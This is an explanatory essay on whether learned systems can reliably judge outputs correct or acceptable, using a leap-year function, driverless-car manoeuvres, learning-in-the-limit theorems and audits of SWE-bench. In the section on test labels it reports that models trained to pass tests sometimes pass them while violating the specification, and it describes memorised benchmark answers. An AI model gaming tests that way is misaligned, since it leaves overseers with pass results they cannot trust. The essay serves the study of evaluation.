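# Whether Learned Systems Can Judge What Is Correct or Acceptable in Safety-Critical Tasks

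## What it means to judge an output correct or acceptable

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting it to examples instead of writing every instruction by hand. Such software now writes computer programs and drives cars on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Both jobs involve producing an output, such as a block of code or a lane change, that looks like what a competent person would produce, and telling whether that particular output is right. These two abilities are easy to confuse, but a system can have the first without the second. Where mistakes injure people, whether anyone can rely on the result depends on the second. Whether a learned system can make that judgment is partly an experimental question and partly a philosophical one.

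### A leap-year function

Suppose a programmer asks a code-writing system for a function that takes a year and returns true if it is a leap year. The system produces one line, which tests whether the year is divisible by 4. The programmer tries 2023 and gets false, tries 2024 and gets true, and accepts the function. But the function is wrong, because in the Gregorian calendar a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The function returns true for 2100, which is not a leap year.

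The one-line version is *plausible*, meaning that it resembles the valid examples the system learned from, whether or not it is right. The short rule gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099 (including 2000, which is divisible by 400), so nobody could tell the two rules apart from examples in that range. Finding the error requires a *specification*, a statement in ordinary or formal language of what the program must do. An output is *correct* when it meets its specification, so correctness depends on what somebody stated. If the request doesn't name a calendar, there is no settled answer for the year 1500, which was a leap year in the Julian calendar then in force but not under the Gregorian rule projected backwards.

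Now suppose the system returns a version that handles 2100 correctly, using an unexplained chain of bit operations and large constants. It meets the specification, but the people who maintain the program may still reject it because none of them could change it with confidence. An output is *acceptable* when it meets the standard that the responsible people or the law apply, including any unwritten requirements. A *verdict* is a decision about whether an output is correct or whether it is acceptable.

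Safety engineers make a similar distinction. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) separate verification, which includes checking a program against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the stated requirements would keep the whole system safe where it will operate. Verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but a program that meets a poor specification can still be hazardous. Validation cannot be guaranteed to be accurate because it depends on people having identified the hazards and described the system's surroundings properly. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that description often the most fault-prone part of the engineering effort.

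### A stopped delivery van

A car comes up behind a delivery van that has stopped in its lane, on a road with a solid center line. Is it acceptable for the car to cross the line to pass the van?

Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code forbids crossing a solid white line on the driver's own side, but allows it "if necessary, provided the road is clear" to pass a stationary vehicle. Someone still has to decide whether passing is necessary when the driver of a stopped van may be back in ten seconds, and how much empty road counts as clear.

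California's text is stricter. The California Vehicle Code's *Section 21460* (2024) bars drivers from going left of double solid yellow lines, except for left turns, U-turns and lanes that official signs have reassigned. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* adds an exception for when signs direct drivers to the other side because their own is closed or blocked. Neither makes an exception for passing an ordinary stopped van. Human drivers cross the lines to pass one anyway, and so do the driverless taxis of Alphabet's Waymo. In Katherine Bindley's Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, says that the rule against crossing a double yellow line conflicts with the rule against obstructing traffic, and that a person stuck behind a delivery truck would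 cross.

That is the company's account of its own product, and it does not make the manoeuvre lawful. But lawful and acceptable are different standards even for people. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a study of how to represent traffic rules in software for automated vehicles, points out that some violations by human drivers are excusable and go unpunished. People who share the road also disagree about what is acceptable. One San Francisco resident whom Bindley interviewed had once sat in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car while its owners unloaded furniture, and she welcomed the bolder driving. Another, who had watched a Waymo start to accelerate the moment he had walked clear of its front end, liked the cars better when they kept strictly to the law.

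*Judgement* here means the ability to reach reliable verdicts in cases like this one, which no written rule or past example settles. This working definition implies nothing about minds.

### Learning from examples

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training usually starts with nearly random weights. For each of a great many examples, a procedure compares the model's output with the recorded answer and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a language model, the recorded answer is the next fragment of text. For a driving model, it may be what a human driver did next. Nobody writes down the rule that results. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the hope that a system that works on its training examples will work on all similar ones. In the leap-year case, the result depends on whether 2100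 counts as similar to 2024.

This kind of training aims to make a model's output resemble the text it was trained on. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) divide the set of all plausible strings of text into valid strings and errors. In its first stage of training, a model learns how probable each string is from text that isn't labelled as right or wrong. In their "Is-It-Valid" task, by contrast, every training string is labelled as valid or an error, and the learner has to predict the labels of new strings. They argue that generating only valid text is in a sense harder than this task, because a generator that never errs has implicitly judged whether each candidate is valid.

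If so, models should find checking easier than writing, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes that pattern as common across several kinds of task. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared models with people instead. It reported that models which regularly beat people at generating text and images did worse than people at picking out the right output and at answering questions about generated content. Both findings can hold, since a model may check better than it writes and still check worse than a careful human. The 2023 experiments used GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so they are poor evidence about how today's models compare with people.

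There is stronger evidence that a model can accurately tell right answers from wrong ones without being able to produce the right ones. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for a certain kind of model. Its test case was the Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Such a trip is quick to check but can be very slow to find. A small language model trained to recognise these cycles generated no correct ones.

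### Classifiers and their two kinds of mistake

A *classifier* is a model that sorts its inputs into a fixed set of labels, such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian" or "valid" and "error". A *learned judge* does this for outputs. It takes a task and a proposed output and returns either a verdict or a score, which becomes a verdict once someone chooses a threshold. How well it can judge depends on the subject. For example, Kalai and colleagues explain that a classifier can learn to spot misspellings because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot learn to spot a false birthday for someone absent from its training data, because birthdays follow no pattern.

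A judge can make two kinds of mistake. A *false accept* is a wrong or unacceptable output that the judge accepts, such as the function that fails in 2100, or a decision to cross the line where a bend hides an oncoming cyclist. A *false reject* is a correct or acceptable output that the judge rejects, such as a correct function in an unfamiliar style, or a safe pass around the van that the car is waiting behind. For a given judge, a stricter threshold usually reduces false accepts but increases false rejects.

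A judge can accept a wrong output or reject a good one, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 functions are wrong. A judge that accepts every function is 95% accurate. A second judge that rejects 45 of the wrong functions and 38 of the good ones is 95.7% accurate. Their accuracy is nearly the same, but the first judge accepts 50 wrong functions and the second accepts 5.

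False rejects also cause problems, including safety problems on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss guards, components that monitor a main system and intervene when it is about to do something dangerous. A guard has to catch every hazard without excessive false alarms, because each intervention is an abrupt event such as hard braking. Braking hard for a shadow, for example, would endanger the driver behind.

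### Why average accuracy is not enough

A task is safety-critical when a mistake in it can kill or injure people. The same code may be harmless in one setting and safety-critical in another. A leap-year error in a diary application makes someone miss an appointment, while the same error in software that schedules drug doses could injure or kill a patient.

The rule that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year is wrong for only three years in the calendar's full 400-year cycle, so its accuracy is 99.25%. All three errors fall on century years, and every copy of a program that uses the rule fails on the same day. Average accuracy does not show where failures occur or how severe they are, and a safety argument needs both pieces of information.

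Safety engineers also aim for failure rates far lower than ordinary accuracy scores can express. For airliners, Bloomfield and Rushby put the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure at about $10^{-9}$ per hour of flight. For cars, they start from the United States rate of a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles and argue that the public would want automated cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Their evidence for that multiple is thin, mainly a remark by a Volkswagen chief executive and the harsh reaction to one accident in San Francisco. But even a tenfold improvement would mean looking for events that occur about once in a billion miles.

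Testing alone cannot establish such rates. If a system has run for $n$ hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it runs another $n$ hours without failing is only about one half. The figure follows from treating every failure rate $\lambda$ as equally likely beforehand:

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-2\lambda n}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda n}\,d\lambda} = \frac{1/(2n)}{1/n} = \frac{1}{2}$$

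Support for a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years, and even a thousand copies tested in parallel would need more than a century. Aircraft makers can rely on much less testing because they understand their systems. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a calculation showing that if engineers are already 95% confident that a design contains no dangerous fault, $n$ hours without failure justify expecting about $10n$ more. This reasoning may not apply to learned components, because nobody understands comparably well how they work.

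### Measuring verdicts in code and on the road

People can measure how reliable a learned system's verdicts are by giving it outputs whose status they already know, withholding that status, and counting its false accepts and false rejects, preferably on cases unlike those it trained on. Whether reliable verdicts amount to judgement in a fuller sense is a separate question. Smith, in *Reckoning and Judgment*, reserves that word for deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action, and calls what computers do reckoning. A system could score perfectly on such a test and still lack judgement in Smith's sense, which would not make its verdicts any less accurate.

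The measurement requires someone to know the right answer, and programming and driving differ greatly in this respect. Much of what a program must do can be checked by running it. Anyone can run the leap-year function on 2100, compare the result with the calendar, and get the same outcome each time. Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, but there is little room for dispute about the results on those inputs.

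Engineers have tried to translate traffic law into temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order and timing of events, so that software can check a recorded journey against it. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys these attempts. A safe following distance can be written as an inequality, $d \geq d_{\min}$, but much of the law is harder to express this way. Encoding a whole traffic code is so laborious that researchers often begin with a subset, such as the rules for motorways. Where rules conflict, one proposal is a "rulebook" that ranks them so that the car breaks the less important one, though someone still has to decide the ranking.

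The outcome of a manoeuvre does not show whether it was acceptable. A car that crosses the centre line on a blind bend and meets nobody has still made an unacceptable manoeuvre, and avoided a collision only by luck. When a car waits behind a van instead of overtaking, the outcome provides no evidence about whether overtaking would have been safe.

Other people can also change what is acceptable from one minute to the next. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes an incident of 6 November 2026 on Interstate 280 near San Francisco. Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break, a routine procedure in which they held traffic behind their cars while a crew cleared debris. A driverless Waymo came up to the stopped line, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, and an officer swerved a cruiser into the gap. Waymo's cars drive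 round stationary delivery trucks through open road with the company's approval, but here the road was open only because the police were keeping it empty. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, the Highway Patrol confirmed the blocking manoeuvre, and the car then stayed back with the other traffic. Waymo had not commented when that account appeared, so it leaves open whether the software failed to recognise a traffic break or recognised one and chose badly.

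The officers on the freeway judged the driving on the spot. California also has a slower procedure, which began on 1 July 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) described it in advance. Police who see an automated vehicle break a traffic law may issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer, and the Department of Motor Vehicles then reviews the incident and investigates where necessary. Developers who want labelled examples of unacceptable driving have to build them from human decisions like these, which are made one incident at a time and mostly after the event.

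## What formal results say about learning to judge from examples

Published code and recordings of human driving consist mostly of examples that somebody found good enough. Labelled mistakes are much rarer, so it matters how much a learner can work out about invalid output from valid examples alone. Computer scientists have studied a mathematical version of this problem since 1967. In that version, a learner given only valid examples can nearly always learn to produce more valid output, but it can seldom learn to recognise invalid output.

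### A model of learning from valid examples

In 1967 Mark Gold proposed a model of learning a language from examples, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when learning in this model is possible. The Gold-Angluin model treats a language as just a set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English, the true statements about birthdays or the correct programs for some task. The learner is a computer program with a possibly infinite list of candidate sets $L_1, L_2, L_3, \ldots$. One of them, $K$, is the real set of valid strings. The learner can check whether any given string belongs to any given candidate, but it is not told which candidate is $K$.

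A collection is countable if its members fit into a numbered list. Requiring countability is a mild restriction, because a single list can include every set that a finite text or a computer program can define. To make that list, one can put all texts in order of length.

An imaginary opponent, the adversary, chooses $K$ and reveals its members one by one, in any order, as long as every member turns up eventually. The learner never sees a string marked as invalid, and nobody tells it whether its answers are right. After each new example it has to answer again. Researchers have studied three tasks in this setting:

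- In *identification*, Gold's original task, the learner names the candidate that it takes to be $K$.
- In *generation*, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) added in *Language Generation in the Limit*, the learner names a member of $K$ that has not appeared yet.
- In *detection*, which Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) added in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, the learner can inspect the outputs of another system and has to say whether all of them belong to $K$. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible but false output.)

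A learner succeeds *in the limit* if all its answers are right from some point on. It may change its answer many times before then, and it need not detect when it has reached that point.

### Integers with an unknown lower end

Suppose the valid items are integers. The learner knows that $K$ contains either all integers or only those from $-n$ upwards, for some unknown $n \geq 1$.

Generation is easy here because every candidate contains all the positive numbers. The learner can be right from the first step by naming a positive number larger than any it has seen.

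Identification is impossible. If the smallest example so far is −40, $K$ may start at −40, −41 or −1,000, or have no lower end, and the examples fit all these sets. Unless a finite list of valid numbers includes −41 or a lower number, it cannot show whether −41 is valid.

The adversary can prevent even a clever learner from settling on the right answer. It shows −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards". The learner must eventually guess this, or it would fail when that was the true set. The adversary then shows −2 and continues with larger positive numbers until the learner guesses "from −2 upwards", then shows −3, and keeps repeating this process. Every integer is eventually shown, so $K$ is the set of all integers, but the learner has guessed a set with a smallest member infinitely many times. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give almost the same proof for sequences of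 evenly spaced integers.

The same strategy defeats a detector. A system whose outputs include every integer is free of errors only if $K$ has no lower end. At each stage, the adversary waits until the detector reports an error, which it must eventually do because $K$ might stop at that stage's lower limit. Over infinitely many stages, $K$ turns out to have no lower end, so the detector keeps reporting errors even though the system makes none.

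Now suppose someone tells the learner that −57 is invalid. This also rules out every number below −57, because any candidate that contains one of them also contains −57. If −40 is still the smallest valid number seen so far, only 17 candidates remain, those that start somewhere from −56 to −40. The learner can guess that the set starts at the smallest valid number it has seen, and it will be correct from then on once the true lowest number appears. If $K$ is the set of all integers, no number is ever labelled invalid, so the learner should guess "all integers" until it sees such a label.

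### Why generation nearly always succeeds

A valid example rules out only the candidates that don't contain it. A learner that sees only valid examples can therefore never rule out a candidate that contains all of $K$ plus some invalid strings.

Angluin showed that identification is possible exactly when every candidate has a "tell-tale", a finite group of its members that does not fit inside any smaller candidate contained in it. Once the learner has seen a candidate's tell-tale, it can rule out every smaller candidate inside that one. In the integer example, the number $-n$ on its own is a tell-tale for the set that starts at $-n$. The set of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite group of integers fits into a candidate that starts low enough. Removing that set from the list makes identification possible.

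Few interesting collections meet the condition. Gold had already shown that identification fails even for the regular languages, which are the sets that very simple pattern-matching machines can recognise. It succeeds for some collections, such as the sets of multiples of $i$ for each positive whole number $i$. The smallest multiple of $i$ is $i$ itself, so a learner that always guesses the multiples of the smallest number it has seen will eventually identify the set. Karbasi and colleagues give this collection as an example where detection is impossible, which appears to be a mistake, but it does not affect their theorems.

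Generation, by contrast, is possible for every countable collection of infinite sets. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove this with a procedure that works without determining which candidate is $K$. At step $t$, the learner considers the first $t$ candidates and drops those that do not contain every example seen so far. It calls a remaining candidate *critical* if it is a subset of every remaining candidate earlier in the list. The critical candidates are therefore nested, and the learner names an unseen string from the last and smallest of them.

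This works because only finitely many candidates come before $K$ in the list. Each of those that is missing a member of $K$ drops out once that member appears. After all of them have dropped out, $K$ remains critical from then on. The last critical candidate is then either $K$ or a subset of $K$, so whatever the learner names is valid.

The procedure may lose coverage by retreating to thinner and thinner parts of $K$, like the learner that names only large positive numbers. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a generator could avoid invalid strings and also come to cover everything valid. They proved that systems that produce text one fragment at a time, including today's language models, can do both only where identification is possible. In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) also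 found that the trade-off between validity and coverage is inherent. However, Kleinberg and Wei have since given a procedure that covers at least half of $K$, in a precise long-run sense, for every countable collection, as Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) recount in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*. No procedure can guarantee more, since the adversary's own examples may use up the other half.

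A narrow generator is of little use to someone who needs a particular answer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with two candidate sets of strings made from the letters a and b. Both contain every string that starts with a. One also contains the odd-length strings that start with b, and the other contains the even-length ones. A learner that chooses its own output can keep producing strings that start with a without making a mistake. But if a user asks for a string that starts with b, examples that start with a don't help, however many there are. A programmer's request or a stopped van is a prompt of this kind, and the system cannot choose an easier one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation in the limit is still possible with prompts, provided every candidate contains arbitrarily long completions of each prompt, but even with two candidates no fixed number of examples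 is enough.

### Detection and labelled mistakes

Karbasi and colleagues prove that, for any countable collection, detection is possible exactly when identification is. To show that identification makes detection possible, they take a learner that can identify $K$ and have it go through all possible strings in order, looking for one that the system produces but the learner's current guess for $K$ leaves out. Once the guess is right, the learner will eventually find such a string if the system produces anything outside $K$.

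Conversely, a learner can use a detector to identify $K$. It runs the detector on each candidate in the list, treating the candidate as a system's output. Valid examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks a member of $K$, and the detector eventually flags every candidate that contains something outside $K$. The first candidate in the list to pass both checks is $K$.

This kind of detector gives one verdict on all of a system's possible outputs, whereas a learned judge assesses one output at a time. Success in the limit is trivial for single outputs, because a judge can reject each string until it appears among the valid examples. Its verdict on any particular string will eventually be right, but at every moment it rejects infinitely many valid strings, including every correct program it has not been shown. Success in the limit is therefore a very weak guarantee for a judge that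 must assess outputs it has not seen before.

Karbasi and colleagues then change the rules so that the adversary shows every possible string, valid or invalid, with a correct label. Detection becomes possible for every countable collection. Once a string labelled invalid is one that the system produces, the detector reports the system as faulty from then on. It never reports a system that produces only valid strings, and it always catches a faulty one because the label for each mistake eventually arrives. Gold had already shown that such labels make identification possible for every countable collection. Kalavasis and colleagues built on his result to show that a generator with these labels can avoid invalid strings and still cover all of $K$.

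Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback, in which people mark bad outputs as bad. The support is limited, because their detector infers nothing about unlabelled strings. It catches a faulty system only after somebody has labelled one of that system's actual mistakes. For the leap-year function, that means labelling its answer for 2100 or another century year that it gets wrong. The label on −57 achieved more because the candidate sets were so regular that one invalid number showed all lower numbers to be invalid. A label on one bad lane change helps the learner judge the next only if acceptable driving has a comparable regularity that the learner can use. The theorem does not provide one, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled mistakes a reliable detector needs.

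### When generation is the harder task

Kalai and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They derive an inequality from their Is-It-Valid task under which a model that judges badly must also generate badly. The set of valid strings, $V$, and the set of errors, $E$, are both finite, and the training text contains no errors. Half the strings in the judge's test come from the distribution of the training text, $p$, and half are drawn uniformly at random from $E$.

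The language model itself serves as the judge. It assigns each string $x$ a probability $\hat{p}(x)$ of generating it, and the judge accepts $x$ if that probability is greater than $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that a string the model generates is an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test strings that the judge misclassifies. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. The last term, $\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$, measures miscalibration. $A$ is the set of strings that the judge accepts, and $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model generates them and how often they occur in the training text.

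The bound follows from adding up the judge's two kinds of mistake. Since each half of the test has equal weight,

$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = \underbrace{1 - p(A)}_{\text{false rejects}} + \underbrace{\frac{|A \cap E|}{|E|}}_{\text{false accepts}}$$

The model generates each accepted error with probability above $1/|E|$, so the false-accept term is no larger than the probability of generating an accepted error. The false-reject term is at most $\delta$ plus the probability of generating a rejected string, which may be an error or valid. Each valid rejected string has probability at most $1/|E|$, so together they contribute at most $|V|/|E|$. The probabilities of generating accepted and rejected errors sum to $\text{err}$, so adding the two terms gives the bound $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \leq \text{err} + |V|/|E| + \delta$.

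Birthdays make a convenient example, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If the judge misclassifies 10% of the test strings and $\delta$ is 0.01, then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 0.20 - \frac{1}{364} - 0.01 \;\approx\; 0.187$$

At least 18.7% of the birthday statements that the model generates are false. If "I don't know" counts as a second valid answer, the ratio of valid to false answers becomes 2/364 and the minimum falls to about 18.5%. For facts like birthdays, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues also derive a minimum error rate from the training text alone. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

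Generation is hard here but easy for Kleinberg and Mullainathan because the two groups set the generator different tasks. Kleinberg and Mullainathan let their learner produce any valid output, however narrow the range. Kalai and colleagues study models that try to match the whole distribution of their training text, including rare facts. They point out that a model which always answers "I don't know" makes no errors but does not match that distribution. If the judge is still wrong on 10% of the test, their bound implies that a model that never erred would need a $\delta$ of at least 0.197, while the usual training objective pushes $\delta$ towards zero. Later training can move a model away from that objective, for instance with scoring that rewards admitting ignorance, so Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that such errors are inevitable in every language model.

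The inequality implies that a bad judge means a bad generator, but not that a nearly perfect judge means a good one. Suppose half of a model's output is one particular mistake and the other half reproduces the training distribution. If there are a million possible errors, and the judge accepts this one but gets everything else right, its error rate on the test is only 0.00005%, because the test draws errors uniformly and so rarely includes this mistake.

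### Unlimited time, sharp lines and truthful labels

Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifying assumptions strengthen the negative result. If detection is impossible with unlimited computing power, clean data and a sharp line between valid and invalid outputs, it should be no easier without them. This is reasonable, although real sets of valid outputs may have structure that makes detection easier than in the worst case. But the positive results rest on the same assumptions, so they may not hold if any of these assumptions fails.

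Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result allows the generator unlimited time. If the list of candidates is finite and nobody prompts the generator, they can state in advance how many examples it needs, but no such bound exists for an infinite list. Kalavasis and colleagues replace the adversary with random sampling and show that the probability of failure can fall exponentially with the number of examples $n$, in proportion to $e^{-cn}$. But the constant $c$ depends on the unknown distribution, so nobody can calculate from the theorem when the generator has become safe to use. Random sampling does not make identification possible where it was impossible against an adversary. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), who study the complexity of the task in *Language Generation*, describe Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result as holding "at the level of computability", meaning that a program for the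 task exists, however much computation it requires.

The sharp line between what is in $K$ and what is outside it suits some code, since an answer for the year 2100 either matches the Gregorian calendar or doesn't. It suits driving much less well. Two San Francisco residents can disagree about how boldly a driverless taxi should drive, and then there is no single $K$ to learn. $K$ is also fixed in the model, whereas a few patrol cars can close a stretch of freeway within a minute. Karbasi and colleagues accept that some real statements fit neither category.

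False labels do the most damage to the simplest methods. Karbasi and colleagues' detector reports a system as faulty as soon as one of its outputs is labeled "invalid", so a single mislabeled correct output makes it permanently report a faultless system as faulty. More robust learners may exist. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) lists decades of research on identification from streams that include invalid examples or omit valid ones, including Jain's 1994 extension to infinitely many inaccuracies, provided they are sparse enough. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how wrong labels on the invalid examples affect detection.

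### Errors that never stop

In the generation results so far, a generator succeeds if it stops making errors after a finite time. Real language models keep making errors, so Panigrahi and colleagues allow a generator to err forever and limit only its error rate $\beta$, the largest share of steps on which it errs in the long run.

This changes nothing for countable collections, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator already stops making errors. The new results concern uncountable collections, which are too large to put in a numbered list. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) had already shown that generation can be impossible for an uncountable collection even when it is possible for each of two collections that combine to form it. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for every rate $\beta$ above zero, there is a collection for which the lowest rate a generator can achieve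 is $\beta$. For one collection, the adversary can stop any given generator from ever producing a valid string.

They also find collections for which a generator can bring its long-run error rate down to zero but cannot stop making errors. For example, a generator that makes an error at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 errors in its first million steps and a million errors in its first trillion. Its error rate falls towards zero while the number of errors grows without limit, and when driving, each error could injure someone.

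Repetition can also make an error rate misleading. A generator that repeats one valid string 99 times for every new mistake errs on 1% of its steps, though nearly all of its distinct outputs are wrong. Panigrahi and colleagues also study generators that are not allowed to repeat an output, and find the same hierarchy of achievable rates.

None of these theorems gives an error rate for a particular judge of code or driving. "Impossible" means that for every learner there is some valid set, and some order of examples, on which it never settles. A given learner may still do well on the cases that occur in practice, and most of its verdicts may be right. When a theorem shows that learning is "possible", it shows that some procedure exists. A neural network trained on many examples is not that procedure, because it doesn't keep an explicit list of candidates and eliminate them one by one. Anyone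 who wants to know a deployed judge's error rate has to measure it, and for program code the easiest way to get labels is to run tests.

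## What tests establish about code, and what maintainers reject

A *test* runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. A *test suite* is a collection of tests, and a program passes it only if it passes every test. Once someone has written a suite, a computer can run it on thousands of candidate programs and label each one a pass or a failure. The failures among a model's programs provide the invalid examples that published code mostly lacks. But some incorrect programs pass and some correct ones fail, and maintainers of real software reject much of the code that passes.

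### How tests label a patch

SWE-bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. In such a project, a user reports a fault as an "issue", and a contributor proposes a change to the code, called a patch or pull request. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge the patch into the official code.

Each task gives the model an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and the model writes a patch without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests then run on the patched code. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once a patch fixes the issue. The second passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to show that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test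 in both sets. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 that seemed sound. Model developers came to report their scores on this smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, as a standard measure.

Developers also use labels like these to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes attempts like the successful ones more probable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggested in an early study of coding agents (models that can edit files and run commands by themselves) that models trained this way may do better on work that a program can score than on work that it can't. Models trained to pass tests sometimes pass them while violating the specification.

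### Wrong code that passes

Suppose a suite contains $k$ inputs, $x_1, \ldots, x_k$, and let $s(x)$ be the answer that the specification requires for input $x$. A program $f$ passes if

$$f(x_i) = s(x_i) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \ldots, k$$

but it is correct only if $f(x) = s(x)$ for every input that the specification covers. If a tester checks the faulty leap-year function on $k$ years picked at random, the chance that all of them miss its 3 errors per 400 years is $(397/400)^k$, which is 47% for 100 tests and still 5% for 400. Proof tools can search for inputs on which a program fails, without anyone having to guess them, and have found some for patches that passed every test.

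A project's existing test suite often contains no test for the fault that a patch is supposed to fix. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, gave three models 212 small tasks from the histories of eight projects written in C. They ran the projects' own test suites where they could, and two doctoral students checked every patch by hand. On FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, all 56 of the patches by OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers tested passed. Yet the students judged only 10 of the model's 75 FFmpeg patches correct, so at least 46 of the 56 passing patches were wrong. In eight of the 75 cases, GPT-4o had not changed the code, and unchanged code passes any suite that doesn't test for the fault.

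GPT-4o is an old model, the other two were small enough to run on a laptop, and each model tried every task only once. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about current models. But the test suites would pass the same wrong patch whoever wrote it, so the weakness in the suites remains.

### Right code that fails

Tests reject a correct program only when they require something that the specification does not. One SWE-bench task asks for a repair to pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Its tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the original author created but the task description never mentions. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check its behavior. Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes one fault, but its tests check repairs to three.

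Even merged code can differ from its description. In Chong and colleagues' sample, one function should return 0 when it receives the wrong kind of data, but the human-written version returns −1. A program that followed the description would fail tests based on that version.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks the tests required particular implementation details, as in the pylint case, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description left out, as in the SymPy case. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws. In total, 82 tasks were flawed, about 16% of all 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs the benchmark independently,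 gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing, which made false rejects much easier to find than false accepts, since a suite that lets wrong code through seldom makes a model fail. The audit also found that models passed some flawed tests because they had memorized the answers. One task, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 connected the parameter with a particular Django release. Such a pass is evidence of memorization and gives little evidence of whether the model can tell right code from wrong.

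OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later in 2026 it audited that one as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A parallel review by engineers, five to a task, found 249, or 34.1%. The audit also covered tests so thin that incomplete fixes could pass. This was the engineers' most common label on 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after the audit.

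OpenAI has an interest in how these benchmarks score its models, but others have found similar flaws. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person's separate audit of the full set, concludes that 15–24% of the cases are unsolvable because the descriptions are ambiguous or the tests are too narrow.

### METR's study of maintainers

Most of the flaws that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified cause tests to reject good code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) examined whether maintainers would accept code that passes the tests. METR recruited two active maintainers from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest, all projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues, written by four versions of Anthropic's Claude and by OpenAI's GPT-5, and either accepted each patch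 or requested changes.

METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch, and it included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these. To adjust for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. This assumes that maintainers are equally likely to reject good patches from models and from people.

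After the adjustment, the automated grader's pass rate was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so its size depends heavily on the project or the reviewer.

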